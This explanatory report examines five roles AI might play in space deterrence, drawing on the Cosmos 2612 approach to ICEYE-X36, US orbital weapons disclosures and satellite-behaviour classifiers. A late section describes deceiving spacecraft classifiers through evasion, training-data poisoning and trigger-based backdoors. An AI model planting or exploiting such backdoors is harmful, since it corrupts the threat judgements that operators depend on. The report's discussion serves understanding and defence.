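# The Roles of AI in Space Deterrence, from Identifying Threats to Directing a Response

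## What are the five roles, and what are they meant to deter?

Space deterrence is the effort to discourage other states from attacking satellites. It depends partly on weapons and partly on a defender's ability to notice an attack, work out who is behind it and decide what to do, sometimes within minutes. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over some of that analysis and decision-making. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* (Hayden, Abel and colleagues, 2020) describes five roles an AI system might play: identifying objects and events in orbit, classifying them as hostile or harmless, predicting what will happen next, generating possible responses, and directing action. The paper was written for Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons. It works through imagined cases and reports no trial of a real system.

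### Satellites and the ways to attack them

Modern armed forces depend on satellites for communication, navigation, intelligence, early warning, targeting and the command of nuclear weapons (West, *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*, 2026). An enemy who cuts off those services gains an advantage on the ground, at sea and in the air. Satellites are also exposed, because each follows a path that other states can track and predict, and carries limited fuel for leaving it. Hayden and colleagues argue that this makes space attractive to a weaker state, which can concentrate on a few valuable targets that a stronger opponent relies on and struggles to defend.

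Discussions of space deterrence often refer to two regions of orbit, low Earth orbit and geostationary orbit. Low Earth orbit extends to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground. A satellite in its lower part travels at seven to eight kilometres a second, circles the planet in about an hour and a half, and stays in view of a ground station for only a few minutes at a time. Companies that want continuous coverage from low Earth orbit therefore use many satellites, and a network of thousands or tens of thousands is called a mega-constellation. Geostationary orbit lies about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to rotate once, so it stays over the same spot, which suits communications relays and missile-warning sensors.

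The difference affects how much warning a defender gets. A missile from the ground can reach low orbit in minutes, and two satellites on crossing low orbits can pass each other in a fraction of a second. In geostationary orbit, where neighbouring satellites travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed, one may take days to drift towards another.

An attacker can target a satellite, its ground stations or the radio links between them. According to Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit*, the Secure World Foundation, a US non-profit that publishes a yearly survey of weapons for such attacks, tracks 13 countries across five categories of offensive capability, with effects that range from reversible to permanent. Jamming, one of the milder attacks, drowns a radio signal in noise, and its effect ends when the jamming stops. Dazzling shines a laser into a satellite's sensor,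 which blinds it temporarily or, with enough power, permanently. A cyber attack corrupts software or data, and can enter through the ground stations.

A satellite can also attack another by manoeuvring close to it and staying there (a proximity operation), then jamming, seizing or ramming it. West notes that the Soviet Union tested orbital interceptors from the late 1960s and that the United States ran its own intercept experiment in 1986. Inspection and repair require much the same manoeuvre, so observers cannot tell the purpose from the approach alone.

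The last threat is a missile launched from the ground. Russia used one to destroy one of its own satellites in 2021, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris, according to Space.com's *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*. The debris put astronauts aboard the International Space Station at risk, including Russians.

### Deterrence and its four factors

Hayden and colleagues define deterrence as the ability to discourage an aggressor by lowering an attack's chance of success, reducing what the attacker would gain, or demonstrating that retaliation will follow. The first two are forms of denial, and the third is punishment. A constellation with plenty of spare satellites deters by denial. Retaliation means harmful action against a state because of an attack attributed to it, so dodging an attack or launching a replacement satellite does not count.

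Deterrence depends on what the potential attacker believes. Bernstein (2019), in *Contemporary Deterrence Challenges*, a set of slides for the US National Defense University, lists three perceptions that deterrence tries to shape: the benefits of acting, the costs of acting and the consequences of restraint. The last is easy to forget, but a government that expects to lose its satellites even if it waits has little reason to hold back, however frightening the punishment.

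For a way to judge whether a threat deters, Hayden and colleagues turned to a framework by two Sandia analysts, Bonin and Reinhardt (2019), in *Deterrence & Nuclear Strategy*. Effectiveness in this framework is the product of four factors:

effectiveness = communicated × credible × capable × calculated

Reinhardt and Lakkaraju (2019), in another set of Sandia slides with the same diagram, explain each factor. The defender must issue a threat, and the attacker must receive and understand it. To be credible, the threat must fit the defender's principles and be rational to carry out. Capability means that the defender can carry out the threat and that doing so would hurt the attacker. The attacker must also take the threat into account when choosing what to do.

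Because the four factors are multiplied, one weak factor can sharply reduce the result. With invented scores between 0 and 1, four factors at 0.9 give a product of about 0.66. If the attacker hardly believes the threat, so that credibility falls to 0.2, the product drops to about 0.15, although the average score is still 0.73. Raising one of the other factors to 1 then increases the product only to 0.16, while raising credibility to 0.4 doubles it to 0.29. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, however high the other three are.

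Hayden and colleagues do not quantify the four factors, and they warn that the factors depend on one another, so they can't be adjusted independently. The framework also focuses mainly on punishment, describing a counter-threat that inflicts pain, although a satellite constellation that can keep working through an attack also deters, without hurting anyone. This limits the framework's use for AI in orbit, where much of what an AI system could do is dodging, rerouting and repairing.

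### The weapons that the United States announced in September 2026

In August 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told a symposium that his command needed "credible, acknowledged, kinetic and non-kinetic fires" to restore deterrence, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Kinetic weapons destroy by physical force, while non-kinetic ones, such as jammers, interfere by other means. "Acknowledged" here means the same as "communicated" in the four factors.

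On 14 September, Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, whose department includes the Space Force, told a conference in Maryland that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could protect the Joint Force (the US armed services acting together) from an adversary's attacks. Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has ‘On-Orbit Space Control Weapons’*, called this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement so far that it operates offensive capabilities in space. Meink described the phrasing as "very well thought out". The next day General Douglas Schiess, the Space Force's chief, confirmed that its personnel operate the weapons and attributed the disclosure to Russian and Chinese advances, according to Novelly (2026) in *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*.

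Officials withheld nearly everything else. According to West, they did not say what the weapons are, how many there are or where, what effects they have, whether they are dedicated weapons or spacecraft with a second purpose, whether anyone has tested them, or when the United States would use them. An accompanying statement, quoted in CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons*, describes "space control" only as a mission that covers kinetic and non-kinetic means for both offence and defence. On 4 November Schiess still declined to discuss the type or mix of weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Chief Keeps Orbital Weapons Details Under Wraps*.

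Outsiders have had to guess what the US weapons in orbit can do. In Smith (2026), *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested jammers, which would create no debris. *北京反对外太空武器化 促美国停止扩军备战*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, relays a *Washington Post* account in which an unnamed US official said that the capability might include destroying satellites that attack American ones. Neither is strong enough evidence to support a conclusion.

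Judged by the four factors, the announcement communicated half of what it needed to. Possible attackers now know that the weapons exist but not which acts would trigger their use, so they can hardly understand the threat. They also have to take the weapons' power on trust. Meink told reporters that discussing specifics would weaken the deterrent, Hindustan Times reported, presumably because an opponent who knows what a weapon does can prepare for it. More communication can therefore mean less capability, which is the dependence between factors that Hayden and colleagues had in mind.

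China and Russia both objected. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space and said that China opposed turning space into a war zone, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026). A reporter had also asked whether China had such weapons in orbit, but the reply published in Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (2026) contains no answer to that question. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called for space to be completely demilitarised and "free of any weapons", CBS News reported. Public statements of this kind are poor evidence of whether either government feels deterred. Samson worried that both governments would cite the American announcement to justify their own offensive programmes.

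None of these accounts connects the weapons with AI. Meink spoke about AI in the same address, which U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026) summarises as a call to defeat "AI-enabled threats". But his reported remarks on AI concerned hacking, programming and the changing battlefield in general. A satellite that jams another on a person's command needs no AI, and nothing in the public record shows that the American weapons work differently.

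### The five roles

AI has a more obvious use in the work that comes before any weapon fires. Space Command's priorities for 2029 to 2033, among which Whiting put space weapons first, also include a command system meant to "enhance machine-to-machine connectivity to support decision making", as Defense Daily reported. The aim is faster links between machines, but that leaves open which decisions the machines would make. The five roles are more helpful on that question.

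For example, a foreign satellite might begin to move towards a military communications satellite in geostationary orbit. In the first role, identification, an AI system would combine readings from telescopes, radars and the threatened satellite's own sensors to establish that something has changed and which object is responsible. In the second, classification, it would judge whether the approach is hostile or accidental. When a satellite falls silent, the cause may also be natural. Mistakes in these two roles affect the later ones, since a prediction about the wrong object is worthless however good the method.

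In the prediction role, the AI system estimates where the approaching satellite will be in an hour or a day, how much time the defender has, and what the damage would be. Generating responses means drawing up courses of action. Hayden and colleagues distinguish operational planning, such as choosing a manoeuvre that increases the distance from the approaching satellite and keeps the communications service running, from strategic planning, which includes estimating how likely each option is to escalate the conflict. In the last role, directing action, the AI system sends the command to fire the thrusters without needing a further order from a person.

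The first four roles produce information or advice. Only the fifth changes anything in orbit, and Hayden and colleagues qualify it with the word "potentially." They relate the roles to a cycle that military strategists use to describe decisions in combat: observe, orient, decide, act. Identification and classification support observing and orienting, while prediction and planning support deciding and acting. They also expect AI to speed up the whole cycle by assessing how well each response worked and learning from the result.

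Hayden and colleagues use the term "AI" broadly. The methods they consider range from linear regression and decision trees, which statisticians used long before the current AI boom, to deep neural networks that learn by trial and error. One military system could use a different method in each role.

### Six cases, seen from the defender's side

Hayden and colleagues applied the roles to two situations. In one, a satellite of Country A threatens a satellite of Country B. In the other, a mega-constellation belonging to Country B loses function. They considered each situation as an immediate threat without warning, a protracted threat that builds slowly, and a crisis in which an attack is under way or has just happened. The AI system always belongs to Country B.

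| Case | What happens | What the AI system does |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, immediate threat | B's satellite senses an unexpected and imminent close pass by a satellite of A with unknown capabilities | Identifies and classifies the threat, predicts the time available, lists responses, directs action |
| Satellite, protracted threat | A's satellite tails a national security satellite of B; its intentions are unclear | Monitors the gap, assesses the other satellite and the threat it may pose, recommends ways to counter it without escalation |
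| Satellite, crisis | The trailing satellite starts to close the gap | Assesses the threat and the time available, lists responses, weighs their potential for escalation, directs action |
| Constellation, immediate threat | The whole constellation suddenly stops working | Looks for the cause, assesses damage, lists options for rebuilding and possibly for retaliation |
| Constellation, protracted threat | Satellites fail one after another over time | Looks for the cause, assesses damage, lists options for rearranging, rebuilding and signalling |
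| Constellation, crisis | A uses an anti-satellite weapon against one satellite, and the debris threatens others | Attributes the attack, predicts the debris field, rearranges the constellation, suggests retaliation, possibly outside space |

Retaliation appears in two of the six cases, and in both the AI system suggests it but does not carry it out. The system does direct movement and repair, by steering the threatened satellite or rearranging the constellation around the debris. Hayden and colleagues describe its task in the satellite cases as recommending, and potentially directing, defensive measures. The distinction between suggesting retaliation and directing defense is not clear-cut, because they let the system direct "manipulation" as well as navigation, and a satellite that pushes an intruder away with a robotic arm may wreck it.

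Attribution is not one of the five roles, but all three constellation cases depend on it. It means establishing which actor, if any, caused an event. An AI system could correctly classify a sudden loss of signal as hostile jamming without identifying who was responsible. That hardly matters if a satellite only needs to move out of the way, but a government that intends to retaliate must know who did it.

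A case similar to the tailing example occurred in 2026, when the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred near a radar-imaging satellite of ICEYE, a Finnish company whose technology has supported Ukraine. According to MeriTalk, Schiess read the manoeuvre as a message that Russia has a capability, and said that the Space Force had tracked the satellite and assessed the implications with Space Command. Reinhardt and Lakkaraju use "deterrence" only for preventing an action, and "compellence" for using a threat to change a course that someone has already taken. By these definitions, threatening Russia to make such a satellite leave would be compellence, though a defender could still try to deter the final approach.

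### In, on and out of the loop

The same five roles can leave people with very different amounts of control. With a human in the loop, the AI system proposes each action, such as a manoeuvre, and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when they can neither approve the action nor stop it in time. An operator who has a stop button but only two seconds to use it is therefore out of the loop for most purposes, even if the manual says they are on it.

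Hayden and colleagues consider the degree of human involvement critical, "especially for retaliatory responses", but varying it was outside the scope of their paper. They focused on how an AI system's performance, vulnerability and explainability might affect deterrence and escalation. They add only that the more painful a response would be, the more it matters that someone is accountable for it, and that this may require a human in the loop.

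## Can AI tell what an object is and whether its behaviour is hostile?

Identification means determining which object a sensor has detected and who owns it, and classification means determining whether an event was natural, accidental, routine or hostile. Computers identify objects fairly well and can recognise many kinds of manoeuvre. Judging hostility is much harder because the same path through space can serve several purposes, and researchers have very few confirmed examples of hostile behaviour to learn from.

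Observers can identify a satellite correctly but still classify it wrongly. According to LeoLabs, a US company that tracks objects in low Earth orbit, the Russian Earth-observation satellite Resurs-P3 made a large manoeuvre in November 2022 after years of inactivity. Observers had known which satellite it was but had assumed it was dead.

### From a sensor reading to a threat label

The process starts with a sensor reading, such as a radar echo or a point of light in a telescope image. A single reading gives little more than a direction or a distance at one moment, so software looks for readings that could belong to the same orbit and joins them into a track. It then adjusts the estimated orbit until the predicted positions fit the readings as closely as possible. Conventional calculation works well at this stage because the laws of motion tightly limit the paths an unpowered object can follow.

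Next, the software compares the track with the predicted positions of known objects. The US military publishes the main public catalogue as orbital element sets, short records from which anyone can calculate where an object will be. A match reveals the object's name and usually its owner. If nothing matches, the object may be new, or a known satellite may have fired its thrusters since its last record. In a case involving the Russian satellite Cosmos 2570, LeoLabs described "urgent action by all parties" to track and identify a new object, now called Object D. The company used a cue from the US squadron that maintains the catalogue.

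The name given to an object in the catalogue can be uncertain. Russia launched Cosmos 2612 with five other satellites in April 2026, and *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (Buitrago Montenegro, 2026) notes that outside observers only presume which of the six catalogue entries it is. The catalogue may also omit some objects for national security reasons, so outsiders can't check every close approach.

AI labels a satellite's behaviour using changes in its orbit. A satellite that departs from its predicted path by more than the usual error has probably manoeuvred. Longer records reveal routines such as station-keeping, the small regular burns that hold a satellite in place. Machine learning, in which software derives rules from examples, helps because there are thousands of satellites and their operators have different habits.

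To judge whether one satellite's approach to another is hostile, an analyst has to combine the behaviour with other information, such as who owns the satellites, whether the owners have an agreement and what the approaching satellite can do. A classifier can attempt the same judgement if someone trains it on examples labelled hostile and harmless. Edmondson, a US Space Force officer, argues in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Empower Intelligence Analysis in the Space Domain* (2025) that AI could help analysts who have more sensor data than they can process. More data may not resolve another difficulty Edmondson describes, which is that China deliberately links its commercial and military space industries, so analysts can't assume that a company's satellite has a civilian mission.

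### The approach to ICEYE-X36

In October 2026, Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, a satellite in low Earth orbit that belongs to ICEYE's US arm. Buitrago Montenegro tested whether the two satellites could have drifted together naturally, using public orbital element sets from April to October, with three to four a day for each satellite.

Such a test depends on knowing how wrong an ordinary prediction is. Buitrago Montenegro used old records to predict each satellite's position at the time of a later record, then measured how far the prediction was from the recorded position, leaving out periods with manoeuvres. For the position of one satellite relative to the other, the 95th-percentile error (the level that 95% of errors should stay below) grew from about 1.3 kilometres after one day to 18 kilometres after five days and 213 kilometres after two weeks.

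Buitrago Montenegro then took the last records available at each of seven cut-off times before the closest approach and calculated where the satellites would have been if neither had fired its thrusters again. Natural drift was rejected as an explanation if the calculated relative position differed from the observed one by more than three times the expected error. This threshold was cautious, because the largest error in 5,087 comparisons without manoeuvres was 2.25 times the expected error.

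To find out which satellite was responsible, Buitrago Montenegro repeated the calculation, removing only one satellite's manoeuvres and keeping the other's observed path. The last three columns of the table give the discrepancy as a multiple of the expected error.

| Days before closest approach | Predicted separation without manoeuvres | Both satellites' manoeuvres removed | Only ICEYE-X36's removed | Only Cosmos 2612's removed |
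|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.04 km | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1.48 | 4 km | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2.08 | 659 km | 195 | 0.2 | 367 |
| 3.21 | 345 km | 46 | 0.1 | 96 |
| 5.33 | 342 km | 16 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 7.33 | 1,564 km | 36 | 0.3 | 65 |
| 10.35 | 1,646 km | 17 | 1.2 | 29 |

Cosmos 2612 was already in place a day and a half before the encounter, and drift alone accounts for the approach from then on. But without Cosmos 2612's earlier manoeuvres, the satellites would have been hundreds of kilometres apart. Removing ICEYE-X36's manoeuvres would have made almost no difference.

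The approach had begun five months earlier, in May, when Cosmos 2612 changed the tilt of its orbit to match that of ICEYE-X36. This change accounted for about two-thirds of its total manoeuvring. On 30 September it climbed about 47 kilometres to a slightly slower orbit, which shifted its position relative to ICEYE-X36. Between 10 and 12 October it came back down about 450 kilometres behind the other satellite, then closed the gap.

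Cosmos 2612 stayed within 5 kilometres for 41.4 consecutive hours, including 14.6 hours within 1 kilometre. At their closest, on the morning of 18 October, the satellites were moving at about 0.08 metres a second relative to each other, compared with about 94 metres a second when Cosmos 2612 passed 55 kilometres away on 5 October. The long, slow stay is better evidence of a planned operation than the minimum distance, which can't be calculated precisely from public records. The estimate is 39 metres, but with an uncertainty of about 750 metres, so Buitrago Montenegro claims only that the separation fell below 0.79 kilometres, with 95% confidence.

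Other estimates mostly fit that limit. Vantor, a satellite-imaging company, photographed the pair about 1.02 kilometres apart on 17 October, and LeoLabs estimated a later distance of about 500 metres, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian satellite came dangerously close to ICEYE-X36* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Russian satellite dangerously nears European spacecraft supporting Ukraine’s military*, the news agency AFP put the distance at 100 metres, based on orbital tracking data. If AFP worked from the public element sets, its figure is more precise than they allow.

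The attribution is weakened by a change in method. Buitrago Montenegro fixed the decision rules in advance but changed two of them after the first run produced no attributable verdict. One of the original rules looked for any detected manoeuvre by either satellite, and the detector had flagged tiny changes in ICEYE-X36's orbit that were probably noise. The test that removes one satellite's manoeuvres was added after the first result, so it carries less weight than a test chosen beforehand. However, the multiple was at least 29 for Cosmos 2612 and at most 1.2 for ICEYE-X36, a gap too large for the choice of threshold to explain. The revised procedure also gave the right answer in seven simulated encounters. Buitrago Montenegro checked only two other real passes, both by the same two satellites, so it is unknown whether the procedure would raise false alarms across thousands of other pairs.

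The method used a standard orbit model, medians, percentiles and fixed thresholds, not machine learning. This is an advantage for a government that wants to make a public accusation, because other people can repeat each step and see how it led to the result.

### What the orbits could not show

The test showed that Cosmos 2612 made the approach, but not that the approach was hostile or unwelcome. Buitrago Montenegro points out that an approach made with the owner's consent would leave the same orbital record. A target that doesn't move may have agreed to the approach, failed to notice it or lacked room to escape.

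Evidence about whether a satellite's owner consented to a close approach has to come from people. Rafal Modrzewski, ICEYE's chief executive, said that the company had moved its satellite in response to earlier Russian manoeuvres, according to The National Wales' *Russian satellite closes in on US radar asset aiding Ukraine* (2026). An owner who had agreed to the approach would be unlikely to do that. His account is compatible with Buitrago Montenegro's finding that ICEYE-X36 behaved passively if the company's moves were small. The largest change that the detector flagged in the satellite's orbit was 0.68 metres a second, and changes of that size are hard to tell from noise.

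The purpose of the manoeuvres is more contested. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, told AFP that he saw no benign reason for them, but that nobody could confirm whether Cosmos 2612 carried a weapon. Greg Gillinger, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, called the approach a rehearsal for an attack and argued that neither surveillance nor radio interference required getting so close. Antena 3's *Reuters*, a Romanian account of the news agency's reporting, includes his view and notes that public data list Cosmos 2612 as a satellite-servicing vehicle.

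Past behaviour doesn't establish whether an object is hostile either. In 2015 the Russian satellite Luch-1 sat between two satellites operated by Intelsat for five months, and no attack followed, according to *See a Russian inspector satellite get up close and personal* (2024). *Checkmate?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, considered several motives for the manoeuvres near ICEYE-X36 in May 2026 and judged physical destruction unlikely. The Dutch satellite tracker Marco Langbroek at first doubted that Russia was pursuing the satellite, but by October he was calling the approach "completely non-consensual", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles*. More data convinced him that the approach was deliberate but did not show what Russia meant to do.

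### Training AI on satellites' routines

A defender who knows how a satellite normally behaves can more easily notice a departure from that pattern. *Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification Challenge*, by Siew, Solera and colleagues, describes a 2024 competition run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that tested how well AI could learn such patterns in geostationary orbit. Entrants received six-month records of satellites' positions at two-hour intervals. Their software had to identify when a satellite started drifting, adjusted its drift or began station-keeping. It also had to determine whether the satellite was station-keeping and, if so, whether it used chemical, electric or hybrid thrusters.

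Of the 2,402 trajectories, 2,000 were simulated, 106 came from detailed US military orbit records and 296 came from public element sets. The share of simulated trajectories was even higher in the training data, at 1,870 of 1,900.

The organisers ranked entries by a measure called F2. It combines precision, the share of reported changes that were real and correctly labelled, with recall, the share of real changes that the software found:

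F2 = (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall)

A perfect entry scores 1, and missed changes lower the score more than false reports do. The winning team, Hawaii2024, scored 0.95 on a partial test set of mostly simulated satellites. On the full set, most of which came from real satellites, its score fell to 0.81. The abstract of the later journal article, *AI Challenge for Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification* (Siew, Solera and colleagues, 2025), gives only the 0.95 score.

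The finalists did worse on other measures. On the full set, they found 53% to 69% of the changes to within 12 hours and correctly classified only 29% to 42% of the behaviour periods. Siew and colleagues suggest that reliance on simulated training data contributed to the decline, since none of the finalists reported adjusting it to resemble the sparser records of real satellites. A military buyer should therefore give little weight to a score based only on simulated orbits.

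The labels also don't identify threats. In the simulated data, "initiate drift" covers both a deliberate move and an accidental loss of position, so an entry could label every change correctly without distinguishing a satellite on its way to a target from one whose thrusters had failed.

### Training AI to recognise a hostile approach

*PairWatch*, a system from Korea University, addresses threat labelling more directly. Kwon and Yoon (2026) argue that software should examine satellites in pairs, because an approach is a relationship between two orbits. A conventional detector that looked at one satellite at a time did worse than chance on real approaches, partly because the target often does nothing unusual.

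PairWatch examines the motion of two satellites over a 14-day window. It uses the speed at which they approach or separate, their overall relative speed and the angle between their orbits. Kwon and Yoon left out the distance between the satellites because an adversary can choose how far away to wait. The system is a neural network that learns to reconstruct the motion of satellite pairs, and it gives a high score to windows it reconstructs badly. Its distinctive feature is comparing moments with similar relative motion even when they are days apart, so it can link an approach at a given speed with the later retreat at the same speed.

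The benchmark contains 359 windows. Eleven come from documented close approaches by Russian inspector satellites between 2017 and 2020, and 100 are simulated hostile approaches. The rest are harmless cases, such as neighbouring Starlink satellites, scientific satellites flying in formation and routine station-keeping. All 11 Russian approaches were reserved for testing.

Kwon and Yoon report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen approach scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless pair, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PairWatch scored 0.885 on the full test set. It scored 1.000 in separating the 11 real approaches from 82 harmless windows, but that comparison left out TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two German radar-mapping satellites that fly in a close, peaceful formation. Against this pair PairWatch scored about 0.60, and the three other neural networks in the study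 did no better. The two satellites regularly move together and apart, coming as close as about 120 metres, much as an inspector satellite might around its target.

The perfect score also deserves less confidence than Kwon and Yoon give it. They drew 1,000 random samples from the same 93 windows, found that PairWatch separated approaches from harmless pairs in every one, and took this to rule out a small-sample effect. But resampling reuses the existing scores, and because every approach outscored every harmless pair in the original set, the same had to be true in every sample. The lowest score for a real approach was only 0.010 above the highest score for a harmless pair, so adding a few new satellites could make the two groups' scores overlap.

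A more basic problem is that the real examples may not be hostile. Kwon and Yoon call them adversarial, but describe them as approaches between Russian inspector satellites, so both satellites in each pair apparently belonged to Russia. They also tried PairWatch on a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, as it approached a defunct satellite from China's BeiDou navigation system. PairWatch scored this approach above every harmless window in the 82-window comparison. Kwon and Yoon count that as a success, and it suggests that the system can recognise close operations by another country and in a different orbit. But both satellites were Chinese, so PairWatch seems to detect rendezvous regardless of who owns the target.

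Ownership records could remove the TanDEM-X false alarm, since both satellites belong to the same mission. The same filter would also remove the Chinese case and probably all 11 Russian ones, leaving no real approach to a foreign satellite by which to judge PairWatch. Identification matters so much to classification partly because knowing who owns a satellite can settle a case when its motion is ambiguous.

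Another approach is to combine data on a satellite's motion with other evidence of what it is doing. Boumeftah and Kurt (2025), in *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features*, combined orbital data with measurements of radio signals, such as signal strength and the amount of data getting through. They simulated 3,600 encounters between a geostationary communications satellite and another satellite, with equal numbers of benign, covert and threatening cases. A random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 68% correctly from radio data alone, 69% from motion alone and 94.67% from both. The gain was largest for covert satellites, which made subtle manoeuvres and jammed only occasionally.

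The result is good evidence that the two kinds of data complement each other, but weak evidence that AI can recognise real hostility. Boumeftah and Kurt simulated all 3,600 encounters and set how each class of satellite behaved. Threatening satellites jammed about 77% of the time, covert ones about 20% and benign ones about 6%. The classifier had to recover those rules, which a real adversary may not follow. Its accuracy also fell as the researchers added more error to the receiver's measurements.

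### Why most alarms would be false

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if hostile behaviour is rare enough. Suppose that a defender screens 10,000 pairs of satellites, of which 5 are truly hostile, and that the classifier catches all 5. It also raises an alarm for 1% of the harmless pairs. That gives about 100 false alarms:

real share of alarms = 5 / (5 + 9,995 × 0.01) ≈ 4.8%

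Fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real, even though the classifier missed nothing and judged 99% of the harmless pairs correctly. Operators who see so many false alarms may stop taking any alarm seriously. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, and a third of all alarms would be real. The rate would have to fall below about 0.05% for most alarms to be real.

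This problem is often hard to see in published tests because they contain far more approaches than ordinary traffic does. Kwon and Yoon report that 91.7% of PairWatch's alarms were real with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, but 11 of the 93 windows in that comparison were approaches. In traffic where 5 pairs in 10,000 are hostile, under 5% of alarms would be real at the same false-alarm rate.

Kwon and Yoon estimate that a scan of about 6,000 objects in low orbit, each with its ten nearest neighbours, would involve 60,000 windows. They claim that PairWatch could screen them without a single false alarm, but they base this on only 82 harmless windows. Even if those windows were independent, zero errors would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, or more than 2,000 false alarms in one scan. The windows are not fully independent, as many come from the same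 few groups of satellites.

A second check can reduce false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. In the example of 10,000 pairs, another test with its own 1% false-alarm rate would reduce the 100 false alarms to about one. Two classifiers that use the same orbital data are unlikely to achieve this, because if one misclassifies a peaceful formation, the other probably will too. A photograph, a radio measurement or a call to the satellite's owner would rule out more false alarms.

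### When a satellite stops working

A defender can track an approaching object and examine its history and perhaps identify its owner, but may have no such evidence when a satellite suddenly stops communicating. A component may have failed, a solar storm may have damaged the electronics, or a fragment too small to track may have hit the satellite. Jamming, a laser or a cyber attack could also be responsible, and none of these requires another satellite nearby. Several causes can look the same from the ground, and the failure may cut off the best evidence, which is telemetry, the satellite's own reports on its condition.

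Blame can be hard to establish even when there is an obvious suspect. ICEYE confirmed to Reuters that ICEYE-X36 kept working after the October encounter. But according to Tom's Hardware, Langbroek cautioned that if it had failed, blaming the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 would have been difficult. The orbital record shows that Cosmos 2612 was nearby, but not whether it fired a laser, sent a signal or merely took pictures. To show that it caused a failure, investigators would need other evidence, such as telemetry from before the loss, a recording of radio interference or debris from a collision.

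Large constellations make coincidences more likely. A hypothetical network of 5,000 satellites with a yearly failure rate of 2% would lose about 100 a year, or roughly two a week, and sooner or later one would fail while a foreign military satellite was passing. An AI system could compare that failure with earlier ones and find it unusual, but an unusual failure may still be accidental. The system would also have almost no confirmed attacks to learn from. None of the classifiers in the MIT, Korean or Canadian work is built to distinguish attacks from accidental failures, though Hayden and colleagues' constellation cases depend on making that distinction.

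### How an adversary could deceive a classifier

An adversary also has good reason to cause such errors deliberately. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to do this and reports tests of attacks on a simulated spacecraft running NASA software. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the classifier's input. A change to a satellite's surface might lead another satellite's camera system to misidentify it, and false or jammed signals could make an object's movements look different. The attacker doesn't necessarily need to know how the classifier works, because a deception developed on one system often works on another.

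Poisoning happens earlier, when the adversary slips misleading examples into the training data. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The classifier works normally until its input contains a trigger the adversary has chosen, such as a particular pattern, and then it gives the wrong answer. Ordinary testing could easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. Thummala and colleagues note that engineers usually train a spacecraft's AI on the ground before launch, so intruders can get in through ground computers and suppliers.

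A state could also influence a classifier through the way it flies its satellites, without breaking into any system. It might make close approaches for years without attacking, so that defenders label such approaches harmless and train their systems on those labels. It could also stage suspicious but harmless manoeuvres to flood a defender with alarms. Because real examples are scarce, a few staged ones would strongly affect what a classifier learns. Russia's satellites already supply every real approach in the PairWatch benchmark.

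Physics limits the deception. To stay near its target, a satellite has to match the target's orbit closely, whatever it looks like to a camera. Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder still, because the adversary has to fool radar, cameras and radio receivers at the same time. The gain from combining data in Boumeftah and Kurt's simulation gives some reason for optimism, but their attackers were not trying to fool the classifier.

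## Can AI predict the next move, and how much time does that leave?

If an object does not fire its thrusters, software can forecast its path fairly accurately for a few days. Software has much less evidence for predicting whether an operator will order a manoeuvre, or why. How much this matters depends on the type of attack. Cosmos 2612 gave months of ambiguous warning before it reached ICEYE-X36 in October 2026, whereas a laser beam arrives before anyone can know it is coming.

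### Four kinds of prediction

The simplest forecast is of where an object will be if it does not manoeuvre. Software starts from the latest estimate of the orbit and calculates the effects of the Earth's gravity and the thin air that slows satellites in low orbit. This method relies mostly on the laws of motion, but AI can help a little, for example by learning the typical errors in predictions for a particular satellite.

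Forecasting whether the object will manoeuvre is harder, because it depends on the operator's decision. Software can extrapolate from past behaviour, so if a satellite has corrected its orbit every two weeks for years, it will probably do so again within two weeks. But a hostile approach breaks that pattern, so a long record of routine burns is little help in predicting when one will begin. Even a record of inactivity can mislead. Observers had presumed Resurs-P3 dead, but it manoeuvred in 2022. A more cautious method is to calculate every position the satellite could reach with a given amount of fuel. The result is a region instead of a path, and it soon becomes too large to be much of a warning.

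The operator's intentions are harder still to predict, because the operator may not have decided yet or may be reacting to the defender. Antena 3's *Incident în spațiu* reports that ICEYE's chief executive told Reuters the Russian side responded with new manoeuvres when the company moved its satellite after the approaches in May. Forecasts of intent are also difficult to check. A position forecast can be checked within hours, but the purpose of a manoeuvre may stay secret for decades, so AI has few confirmed examples to learn from. After the October encounter, LeoLabs still listed intelligence gathering, inspection, coercive signalling, jamming and preparation for later operations as possible uses of the capabilities Cosmos 2612 had demonstrated, ČT24's *Podezřelý manévr. Ruský satelit se přiblížil k družici finské firmy* reports.

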